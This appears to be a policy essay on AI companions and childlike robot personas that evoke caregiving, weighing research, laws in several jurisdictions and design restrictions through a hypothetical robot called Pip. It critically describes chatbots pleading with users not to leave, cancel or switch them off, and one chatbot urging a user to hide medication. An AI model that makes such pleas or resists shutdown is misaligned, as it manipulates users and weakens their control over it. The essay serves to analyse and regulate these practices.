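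The risk that people will leave a faulty system running is potentially the most serious, but it has the least evidence, because nobody in the experiments had a pressing reason to switch the robot off.

### Matching emotional appeal to moral status

The third step, that the machine has no need, is a safe assumption for a toy with a few recorded lines, but it may not hold for every future AI system. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that in both cases designers should make the system evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does.

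Designers can break this rule in two opposite ways:

| | The system shows distress | The system shows none |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot suffer | Users may make sacrifices for nothing ("overshooting") | Users' reactions fit |
| It is suffering | Users' reactions fit | Users may harm it without noticing ("undershooting") |

Schwitzgebel and Sebo illustrate overshooting with a parent who feels drawn to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot when their child needs emergency dental care. They worry about affection strong enough to distort what people do for those with real needs. They do not object to affection for objects as such, which they compare to loving a stuffed animal.

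As an example of undershooting, they imagine a company that keeps a sentient AI with humanlike hopes and fears in a plain box. The AI wants to live, but the box can only display a standard message asking whether to delete the program. Users might press "yes" for a trivial reason, even if they had been told that the box contained a person. A rule against all signs of distress would require every company to design its AI this way, even if the AI were sentient.

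A system can also express the wrong feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe an overworked digital assistant designed to seem content with a 168-hour week. If a company can train a system to sound happy or lonely as it likes, neither the system's cheerfulness nor its pleas are good evidence of how it feels, or whether it feels anything.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025) that companies should avoid making AI seem conscious at all, and that an AI "must not trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers". His main worry is that people who believe such claims will campaign for AI rights, including a right not to be switched off, and draw attention away from humans and animals. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious and calls research on their welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He wants companies to build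 in moments that break the illusion and remind users that they are talking to an AI, and suggests that the law might require them.

The two proposals lead to similar designs for a system that almost certainly feels nothing, but they diverge when experts disagree about a system's moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would have chatbots express uncertainty about their own status and explain why. The more likely a system is to matter morally, the more features they would give it that attract empathy, such as a face or a voice. According to Transformer's *It’s time to take AI welfare seriously*, Sebo doesn't expect the uncertainty to end any time soon. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post, *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023), describes his proposal with Mara Garza to avoid the dilemma by not creating systems of disputable moral status at all. That would work only if companies could tell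 in advance which systems experts would disagree about.

Suleyman's rule is much easier to apply, because a company can remove claims of suffering without first settling what consciousness is. But the rule would also remove those claims from a system that did suffer, and users would have no way of noticing. A company could reduce this risk by keeping pleas out of its product while letting independent researchers look for signs of distress under controlled conditions.

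### Choice, benefit and authority

Many adults know what they are buying. Darling gives the example of an early Fitbit that displayed a flower, which grew as the owner walked more. The flower drew on an instinct to nurture, and owners who wanted to walk more could reasonably welcome it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare emotionally misleading AI to other risky pleasures that free societies allow, such as cigars. They suggest that governments might let companies sell it to adults with a clear label but not to children.

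Labels have limits, though, because a user can read "I am not sentient" beneath an expressive face, believe it, and still feel that the face belongs to someone. Darling thinks that some people might go bankrupt over a social robot while fully aware of what was happening. A buyer who agrees to a cute persona on the day of purchase also hasn't agreed to every request it makes a year later.

Attachment can serve users as well as companies. Patients who tested Catalia Health's robotic weight-loss coaches at home for two months named them, dressed them in hats and scarves and didn't want to give them back, according to Every Goddamn Day's *Cute robots get used to them* (2016). If fondness for the coach helped patients lose weight, it was worth having, although the company should have expected that they would find it hard to return the robots. Hiniker and colleagues would let designers encourage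 attachment only to help users reach a specific goal of their own, never for its own sake or mainly for profit.

Turkle asks whether relationships with machines might feel good and still be "bad for us as moral beings", because people learn to accept care from something that doesn't care. Measured benefits, however large, would not answer this objection. Her former colleague Richard, who was severely disabled after a car accident, told her that some of his carers had hurt him deliberately and that a robot would never do that. He still preferred the person, who "had a story" that he could find out about. His view deserves weight because he had experienced bad human care, but it's one man's preference, and another patient might reasonably choose the robot.

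A modest persona might also stop people from trusting a machine too much. Built In's *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?* mentions research in eldercare suggesting that people are less receptive to suggestions from cute robots. That would protect people from bad suggestions but also make them less likely to follow good ones. Babyish features can also make a speaker seem more honest, so a cute face may lower trust in a system's knowledge while raising trust in the company behind it. A plain statement such as "I get about one in five of these wrong" is a better way to be modest because it helps users know when to be careful. People using the diabetes app did take its stated track record into account.

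Developers can reply that no persona is free of cues. Any humanlike voice suggests some age, and a flat, official tone suggests authority. Turkle objects to something more basic. She calls it a deception whenever a program says "I", in an interview about her latest book quoted in Cooperman's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious* reports the view of Francesca Rossi, of IBM, that language, memory and empathy may each be useful alone but together make a system seem conscious. Suleyman, by contrast, thinks systems that seem conscious will appear only if someone engineers them. If Rossi is right, developers can't remove every cue without removing useful functions, but they can still leave out a plea, which adds nothing to a system's memory or fluency.

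An authoritative adult persona could do more harm than a childlike one, because bad advice can hurt users more than misplaced sympathy. In one conversation collected by Hiniker's team, a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking psychiatric medication and hide the pills from their parents. The team does not report how old the character seemed, so the example shows that deferring to a chatbot can be dangerous, but not that a mature persona makes users more deferential.

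Rare errors can matter as much as common ones, as an example with invented figures shows. If a needy persona led one user in ten to waste £20, the average loss would be £2 per user, the same as if an authoritative persona led one user in 10,000 to make a medical mistake that cost £20,000. Nobody has such figures for a real product, and the experiments found little sign that maturity reliably increases trust. Still, a rule that pushed every developer from childlike personas to confident adult ones could replace a common small harm with a rare large one.

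These replies refute the case for a general ban, but not the case for a narrower rule that developers should not use a cue of youth or need to obtain money, data or more of the user's time unless doing so serves a purpose the user has and would recognise. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction. A group of experts convened by two UK research councils in 2010 wrote its text. The fourth principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that robots are machines. The group welcomed robot toys that comfort people who can't keep pets, but objected to manufacturers who wait until an owner is attached and then claim that the robot has needs that cost money.

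The group found this principle the hardest to word. Its remedy was to let people "lift the curtain" and find out what a robot is, perhaps through a bar code or a public register. That would help a parent choosing a toy, but the children who met Cog responded to the robot as before even after they saw what it was. The word "vulnerable" is also hard to apply, since healthy students have spared pleading robots too. *Vulnerable users* (Collins, 2017) questions whether the principle correctly describes the nature of robots.

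### A robot seal on a dementia ward

A seal robot such as PARO prompts people to care for it although it has no needs, and it may convince some residents that it's alive. It looks objectionable by the first three steps of the argument. But it doesn't sell anything to the person stroking it, and in the Australian trial the working seal led residents to talk more.

Turkle watched Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident, talk to a robot seal after her son had broken off contact. Ruth decided that the seal was sad too. She told it, "It's tough out there," and seemed to comfort herself by comforting it. Turkle stresses that the seal understood none of this. That is a strong reason not to offer it in place of someone who would understand, but it is a weak reason to take the seal away from Ruth when nobody else was coming to see her.

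Dementia makes the case harder. Schwitzgebel and Sebo allow strong feelings in fiction and role-play because people return to their ordinary beliefs when the story ends. A resident who thinks the seal is a living animal may not be able to do that, and a label or a register won't help. The ward would have to justify the seal by its benefits to the resident, without relying on the resident's consent to a game.

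The most likely harm is that residents lose human company. Turkle reports that many families find it easier to leave an elderly parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall or a television. Those families may feel less guilty when they go home, or they may visit less often. A ward could find out by recording visits and staff time with each resident before and after the robot seal arrives. If human contact doesn't fall and residents enjoy the seal, the ward should keep it.

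The ward should also plan for what to do if the seal breaks. When Turkle gave children Furbies, small robotic creatures, most refused a replacement for a broken one because they wanted their own "cured". Residents may feel the same about the seal. The seal also doesn't need to whimper when someone puts it down. Residents can enjoy how it responds to touch without the whimper, which might make them afraid to put it down.

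### A childlike tutor that makes mistakes on purpose

Suppose a robot that looks about five mispronounces a word so that a seven-year-old can correct it. The child may learn by teaching, as children at an English school in Japan reportedly did. But the robot also misleads the child by seeming young and by seeming not to know the word.

The robot's mistakes are easier to defend because children learn by correcting them. But the method can go wrong, as it did with the Furbies Turkle studied. The manufacturer had built the toys to switch over time from "Furbish" to English, but most of the 30 children who took one home believed they had taught it and were proud of the change. A robot tutor should improve only when the child explains the word correctly, so that the child has to know the answer even though the robot's ignorance is pretended.

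The childlike looks need a separate defence. The roboticist Brian Scassellati told Every Goddamn Day that his team makes educational robots cute to get children past the question "Do I want to play with this thing or not?" That is a reasonable purpose, but it no longer applies once the lesson begins. If an adult-looking robot taught just as well while making the same mistakes as a childlike one, designers would have little reason to make a child feel responsible for a robot that seems younger than they are.

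Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that governments might ban sales of emotionally misleading AI to children, though they would exempt play that a child understands as play. The ban could cover a robot vocabulary tutor that gets words wrong on purpose. A teacher can make the mistakes a game by telling the class at the start that the robot will get some words wrong for them to catch. Before the lesson ends, the teacher should also correct any mistakes the children miss. The robot shouldn't act sad when a child wants to stop, because that doesn't help the child learn vocabulary.

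### A companion that will be lonely

When a user tries to cancel a companion app and the companion says it will be lonely, the company gains directly from the user's sympathy. The user has already decided to leave, so it's hard to see what goal of theirs the plea serves. This is very close to the abuse that the British group foresaw in 2010, except that the user pays for a subscription instead of a toy's upkeep.

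A needy plea to stay may not work, since in the goodbye experiments it kept people chatting only briefly and made others more inclined to quit. But a tactic that irritates most people can still make it hard for a few strongly attached users to leave, even if its average effect is small.

The company might answer that the user chose a clingy character and enjoys the drama, which is a fair defence of how the character behaves within the story. But Schwitzgebel and Sebo note that committed role-play relies on ways out, such as a safe word that everyone agrees to respect. Cancelling the account is a way out of the story, so the character shouldn't appear during cancellation. The cancellation page should be written in the company's voice, state what the company will delete and offer a copy of the conversations.

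Uncertainty about a companion's moral status does not justify having it tell customers that it will be lonely if they cancel. If the companion feels nothing, the statement is false. If it could be lonely, the duty to look after it would fall mainly on the company that created it and profits from it, not on a customer who can no longer afford the monthly fee. A company that believed its companions would suffer would need a plan to look after every cancelled one, rather than a message asking the customer to keep paying.

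A plea that comes a week earlier, in the middle of an ordinary chat, is harder to judge. Users can't tell from the words "Please don't forget me" whether they are reading harmless role-play or the result of training the model to keep subscribers. Hiniker and colleagues would therefore forbid companies to optimise chatbots for engagement or attachment. A company that never rewards its model for subscription renewals removes at least one cause of such pleas, and it could let users who like a needy character turn that behaviour on themselves.

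## Existing rules and possible restrictions

From 1 January 2027, a Washington State law will require companies to try to stop their companion chatbots from acting lonely or hurt when a child wants to leave. Other laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure, self-harm or manipulation in general. None of the laws below restricts a persona's apparent age.

| Law | In force from | Does it restrict pleas when a user leaves? | Whom that restriction protects |
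|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Only if they amount to manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Everyone |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | – |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Yes, if they obstruct the user's exit | Everyone |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Partly, by restricting simulated emotional dependence | Minors |

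Bans on sexualised childlike personas rest on child protection, not on concern about users' caregiving.

### American state laws

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's law as the first comprehensive attempt by a state to regulate companion chatbots for minors. When companies know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to a chatbot and suggest a break every three hours. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that those two states' newer laws ban manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, while California's has no comparable ban. New York also passed a companion law in 2025. Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, writes that California and New York let users decide what form these relationships take and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm.

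Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), goes further by listing techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. One is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. Others include asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents.

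These bans apply only if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. They would not help the adults who ended up reassuring their AI companions of their love. The clause on simulated feelings also doesn't describe messages that provoke curiosity ("I want to say one more thing"), which kept people chatting much longer than needy pleas did. The list of techniques is open-ended and includes statements designed to discourage breaks, so a court might decide that it covers these messages. It is also unclear whether the bans cover a plea in the middle of a chat, before the user has mentioned leaving.

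The definition of a companion chatbot matters as much as the list. It covers systems that converse in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. A talking toy could qualify, but a robot seal that can't hold a conversation would not. A childlike vocabulary tutor would be exempt if a school used it only for set learning goals and it offered no open-ended companionship. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that ordinary companies' customer chatbots may come to fit the definition as they become more conversational.

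Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots with Private Right* (2026) explains that private individuals can sue under Washington's law. A business group quoted in Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) objected that letting lawsuits define the standards would leave even careful companies unsure what to do. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. That criticism is fair for the ban on "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", because identifying a violation depends on taste and on the company's intentions. It is much weaker for the ban on acting hurt when a user says goodbye, because anyone can test this by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading the reply.

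Oregon's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. If "emotional dependence" includes a chatbot acting as if it needs the minor, the law would restrict a needy persona throughout the conversation, not just at the end.

### China's measures

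China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education if these involve no such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules article by article.

The rule on leaving is broader than Washington's. When a user asks to exit through a button, voice command or keyword, the company must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The rule protects adults as well as children, and it prohibits both pleas to stay and hooks that play on the user's curiosity. It is less clear whether a casual "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to exit.

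Companies also must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This rule resembles Hiniker and colleagues' proposal that companies should not optimise chatbots for engagement. An inspector can't identify a goal from a chat transcript, so they would need to see how the company trained its model and which measures of success it rewarded.

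The measures ban virtual relatives and virtual partners for minors. A chatbot that plays a ten-year-old user's little sister or grandmother would therefore be illegal. The ban depends on the persona's relationship to the user, not its apparent age, so a childlike character who plays a classmate might still be legal.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) proposed a similar ban for older people in its December draft, which would have prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or people with a specific relationship to them. The final measures drop this clause and instead require companies to give older users guidance and prominent risk warnings, and to respond promptly when they ask for help. The measures also encourage companionship services for older people (see the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026).

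A company can therefore offer an 80-year-old in China a virtual grandchild, as long as it doesn't use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The draft ban would have prevented some misuse of family feeling, but it would also have taken the character away from people who knew it was an AI and enjoyed it. No published experiment shows whether a virtual grandchild influences older people more than another friendly persona does, so it is unclear from the evidence which version of the rule is better.

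Fines are low, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would threaten a successful app far more. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't apply to companies that operate from abroad.

### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

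The Act protects vulnerable users. It doesn't limit how helpless a robot may look, but a company would risk breaking the law if it used that helplessness to get a confused pensioner to hand over their savings. A few extra minutes of chat or a wasted £20 would be unlikely to count as significant harm. The Act also requires companion and chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human. That duty began on 2 August 2026, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

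### Developers' own rules

OpenAI has taken a clearer position on claims of feeling than most of these laws. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about how the company designs ChatGPT, says one aim is to avoid implying that the assistant has an inner life. It warns that users could become confused or unhealthily dependent if the assistant seemed to fear death or tried to preserve itself. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm without trying to form emotional bonds with users, but a company that builds a character on an OpenAI model might want something quite different.

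In October 2025, OpenAI also began treating emotional overreliance as a safety issue. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained ChatGPT to notice when someone relied on it as their main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The update clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

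OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model can point out something a user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually want as a decision they have already made. By that standard, a chatbot could remind a departing user that a document is unsaved, but a prediction that they will regret leaving wouldn't justify keeping them talking.

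Mowshowitz also describes a new section under which the model should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. A model that begged a user not to switch it off would be hard to reconcile with that section. But the section is mainly about whether people keep real control, so it may allow a fictional character to plead as long as the off switch works normally.

In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. That could help a model handle a plea that no rule covers, but it gives outside testers fewer rules to check a single reply against. All these documents describe intended behaviour, and only tests of the finished product can show whether it behaves that way.

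Character.AI has made the most drastic change among AI companion companies, banning users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively died by suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

### One persona under five restrictions

A hypothetical small talking robot called Pip has a round face, large eyes and the voice of a six-year-old. For £10 a month, it chats with its owner, remembers their stories and reminds them to take their medicine. When its owner says goodnight, Pip says it will be lonely. When someone reaches for the off switch, it says it is scared, and when someone tries to cancel the subscription, it asks what it did wrong.

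| Restriction | What would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No pleas when a user leaves, cancels or switches off | Pip says "Good night" and nothing more | Its childlike face, voice and conversation |
| An off control outside the persona's reach | The switch and the cancellation page work at once, without involving Pip | Pip could still plead beforehand |
| Limits for children, isolated users or high-stakes advice | These users, or anyone getting medicine reminders, would hear a plain voice | Pip as it is, for everyone else |
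| Disclosure | Pip regularly states that it is an AI | Its face, voice and pleas |
| A general ban on childlike design | Pip gets a plain face and an adult voice | Its pleas, now in an adult voice |

### No pleas at the exit

The ban on pleas has the best evidence, because researchers have observed people sparing a robot that begged and staying longer with a chatbot that acted hurt. The average effects on chat time were small, but the ban takes little away from users, since they have already decided to leave.

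The restriction should cover any attempt to make the user stay, instead of listing forbidden emotions. Otherwise a company could replace Pip's loneliness with a secret that Pip will reveal only if its owner keeps talking. De Freitas said in an interview that tactics people don't recognise as manipulation may be especially harmful, and suggested that regulators might define which of them are acceptable (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*).

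Regulators could test compliance by repeating De Freitas's farewell audit, but they would need many goodbyes to be confident that pleas are rare. If 1.5 per cent of an app's replies to goodbyes contained a plea, the chance of seeing none in 200 tries would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 200 replies without a plea can rule out only rates above roughly 1.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such replies. Some tests should use accounts with months of conversation, because a companion might plead only with long-term users.

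Testers would also have to agree on how to classify borderline replies such as "You're leaving already?" A clear rule would let the chatbot say goodbye but not ask a question or raise a new topic.

That rule needs one exception for messages that offer help, because a user who writes "goodbye" may be thinking of suicide. Both the Washington law and China's measures require companies to respond to signs of self-harm. These messages should preferably use plain language and not be written as a plea from the character.

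Some users would lose drama they enjoy, though Pip's owner, who might like a tearful farewell in a story, could still have one if a set command always ended the story immediately. A farewell can also be worthwhile in itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, and they propose designing companions with a limited lifespan from the start. A companion could give users who end the relationship a brief, warm goodbye without asking them to change their minds.

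### An independent off control

With a separate off control, the request to stop never passes through the model that plays the character. On a robot, the control could be a switch that works even when the software has crashed. In an app, it could be a cancellation page where the character doesn't appear.

No experiment has tested whether such a control makes people more willing to switch a system off. Pip could still say it was scared as its owner reached for the switch, and the owner might then decide not to press it. The stronger argument for the control is safety, because an owner needs to be able to stop a machine even if its persona doesn't follow a request to stop. The control would work best combined with a ban on personas pleading not to be switched off.

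This is the easiest hardware requirement to check. Testers can press the switch while the robot is speaking, moving or offline, and time how long the robot takes to stop. They can also cancel several accounts and see whether any character sends a message before or after the cancellation.

Users would lose very little, but they still need to know what will stop working. An owner who switches Pip off at night should know that it won't remind them about their morning tablets. The device can show this in a plain notice that doesn't make them feel guilty. A robot that needs a second to lower its arms safely can do so after its owner presses the switch.

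### Limits for some users and some advice

The case for special limits is clearest for children, because they may not recognise a plea as a sales tactic. But evidence about their behaviour is thin, and no experiment has tested whether a childlike chatbot influences them more than an adult one. Together, these points support stopping Pip from pleading with children or asking them for money, but not replacing every childlike toy.

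To apply rules for minors, companies would have to know which users are children. Washington's approach applies when a company knows a user is a child or aims its chatbot at children, so it may reward companies for not finding out users' ages. China requires companies to ask users their age and identify minors, which reduces this problem but means collecting more personal information. Regulators could test either system by opening accounts with different stated ages, and by writing like a child from accounts registered as adult.

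Isolated users are much harder to identify. Dong and Wang (2026) argue that China's measures define vulnerable groups too narrowly and propose taking users' mental state into account. This makes sense in principle, since an isolated 40-year-old may need more protection than a sociable 80-year-old. But companies would have to infer users' mental state from private conversations and would often be wrong.

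Suppose 500 of an app's 10,000 users are severely isolated. A detection system finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 400 isolated users and 950 others, so about 70 per cent of the people it restricted would not be severely isolated. The 400 correctly flagged users might also lose a companion they depended on. Giving every user the protection against pleas would avoid this problem.

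The company could keep Pip's personality for conversation and switch to a plain format for high-stakes advice about medicines, money or emergencies, mainly because babyish features can make a speaker seem more honest and distracted people may not correct that impression. Childlike personas have not been shown to make people follow bad advice, however, and replacing Pip with a confident doctor-like persona could create a worse problem. A plain display that gives the dose, the source of the information and how often the system has been wrong would be safer than either persona. Testers could ask a fixed set of medical questions in the middle of ordinary chats and count how often the system fails to switch to the plain format. That format would be a little less charming, and users might be less motivated to listen.

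### Disclosure

Disclosure is the most common restriction, partly because it is easy to write into law. Lawmakers in nearly every American state have introduced chatbot bills in the past two years, and Karpas reports that most focus on disclosure or transparency. A regulator can check compliance by counting the notices in a log, and reading a notice takes users only a few seconds.

However, telling users that they are talking to an AI has little support as a remedy for misplaced protectiveness. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware they are talking to an AI, and that knowing doesn't stop them from responding socially. The robot experiments are consistent with this, since participants could see that the thing pleading with them was a machine. Pip's owner would still hear that Pip is scared after being told it is an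 AI.

The notices are also poorly timed. Washington will require a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. De Freitas's participants chatted for 15 minutes before they said goodbye, so under either schedule they would have seen only the first notice.

Disclosure is more useful when people learn something new from it. Before asking about its owner's health, Pip could say who can read its conversations. It could also say how often it gets reminders wrong before giving one. Regulators could test whether users remember these facts afterwards, as well as checking that the notice appeared.

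### A general ban on childlike design

A ban on childlike design would be the strictest option, and it has the weakest evidence. People rate younger-looking robots as cuter and want more to care for cute ones, but this doesn't show that a childlike chatbot gets more money, data or time from its users than an adult one that says the same things. The ban would also not cover the companions that users described as demanding constant reassurance, because those companions were playing adult partners.

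Regulators would first have to define "childlike". A rule based on apparent age would miss an adult character with a babyish face, and one based on infant features would also cover animal characters such as a seal. Because one person's impression would be unreliable, regulators could ask a panel to estimate a persona's age, but the persona's face, voice and vocabulary might suggest three different ages. A company could then keep whichever feature had the most effect on users and make the others seem older to raise the panel's average estimate.

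Such a ban would remove some products that rely on seeming young or in need of help, including baby-like robots for people with dementia and robot pupils that children teach. It would also cover harmless cartoon characters. An exemption for health care and education would allow the robots, but the ban would then mostly affect entertainment, where adults have the strongest claim to choose for themselves.

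Restricting childlike design could also hurt existing users. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, some users described their companions as "lobotomized", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. If Pip were given a new face and an adult voice overnight, its owner might feel they had lost it. A regulator that chose to restrict childlike design could apply the rule to new personas first and give current owners notice, a copy of their conversations and some choice about when the change happens. A ban on pleas would not need this delay, because Pip would look and sound the same and would only stop asking people to stay.
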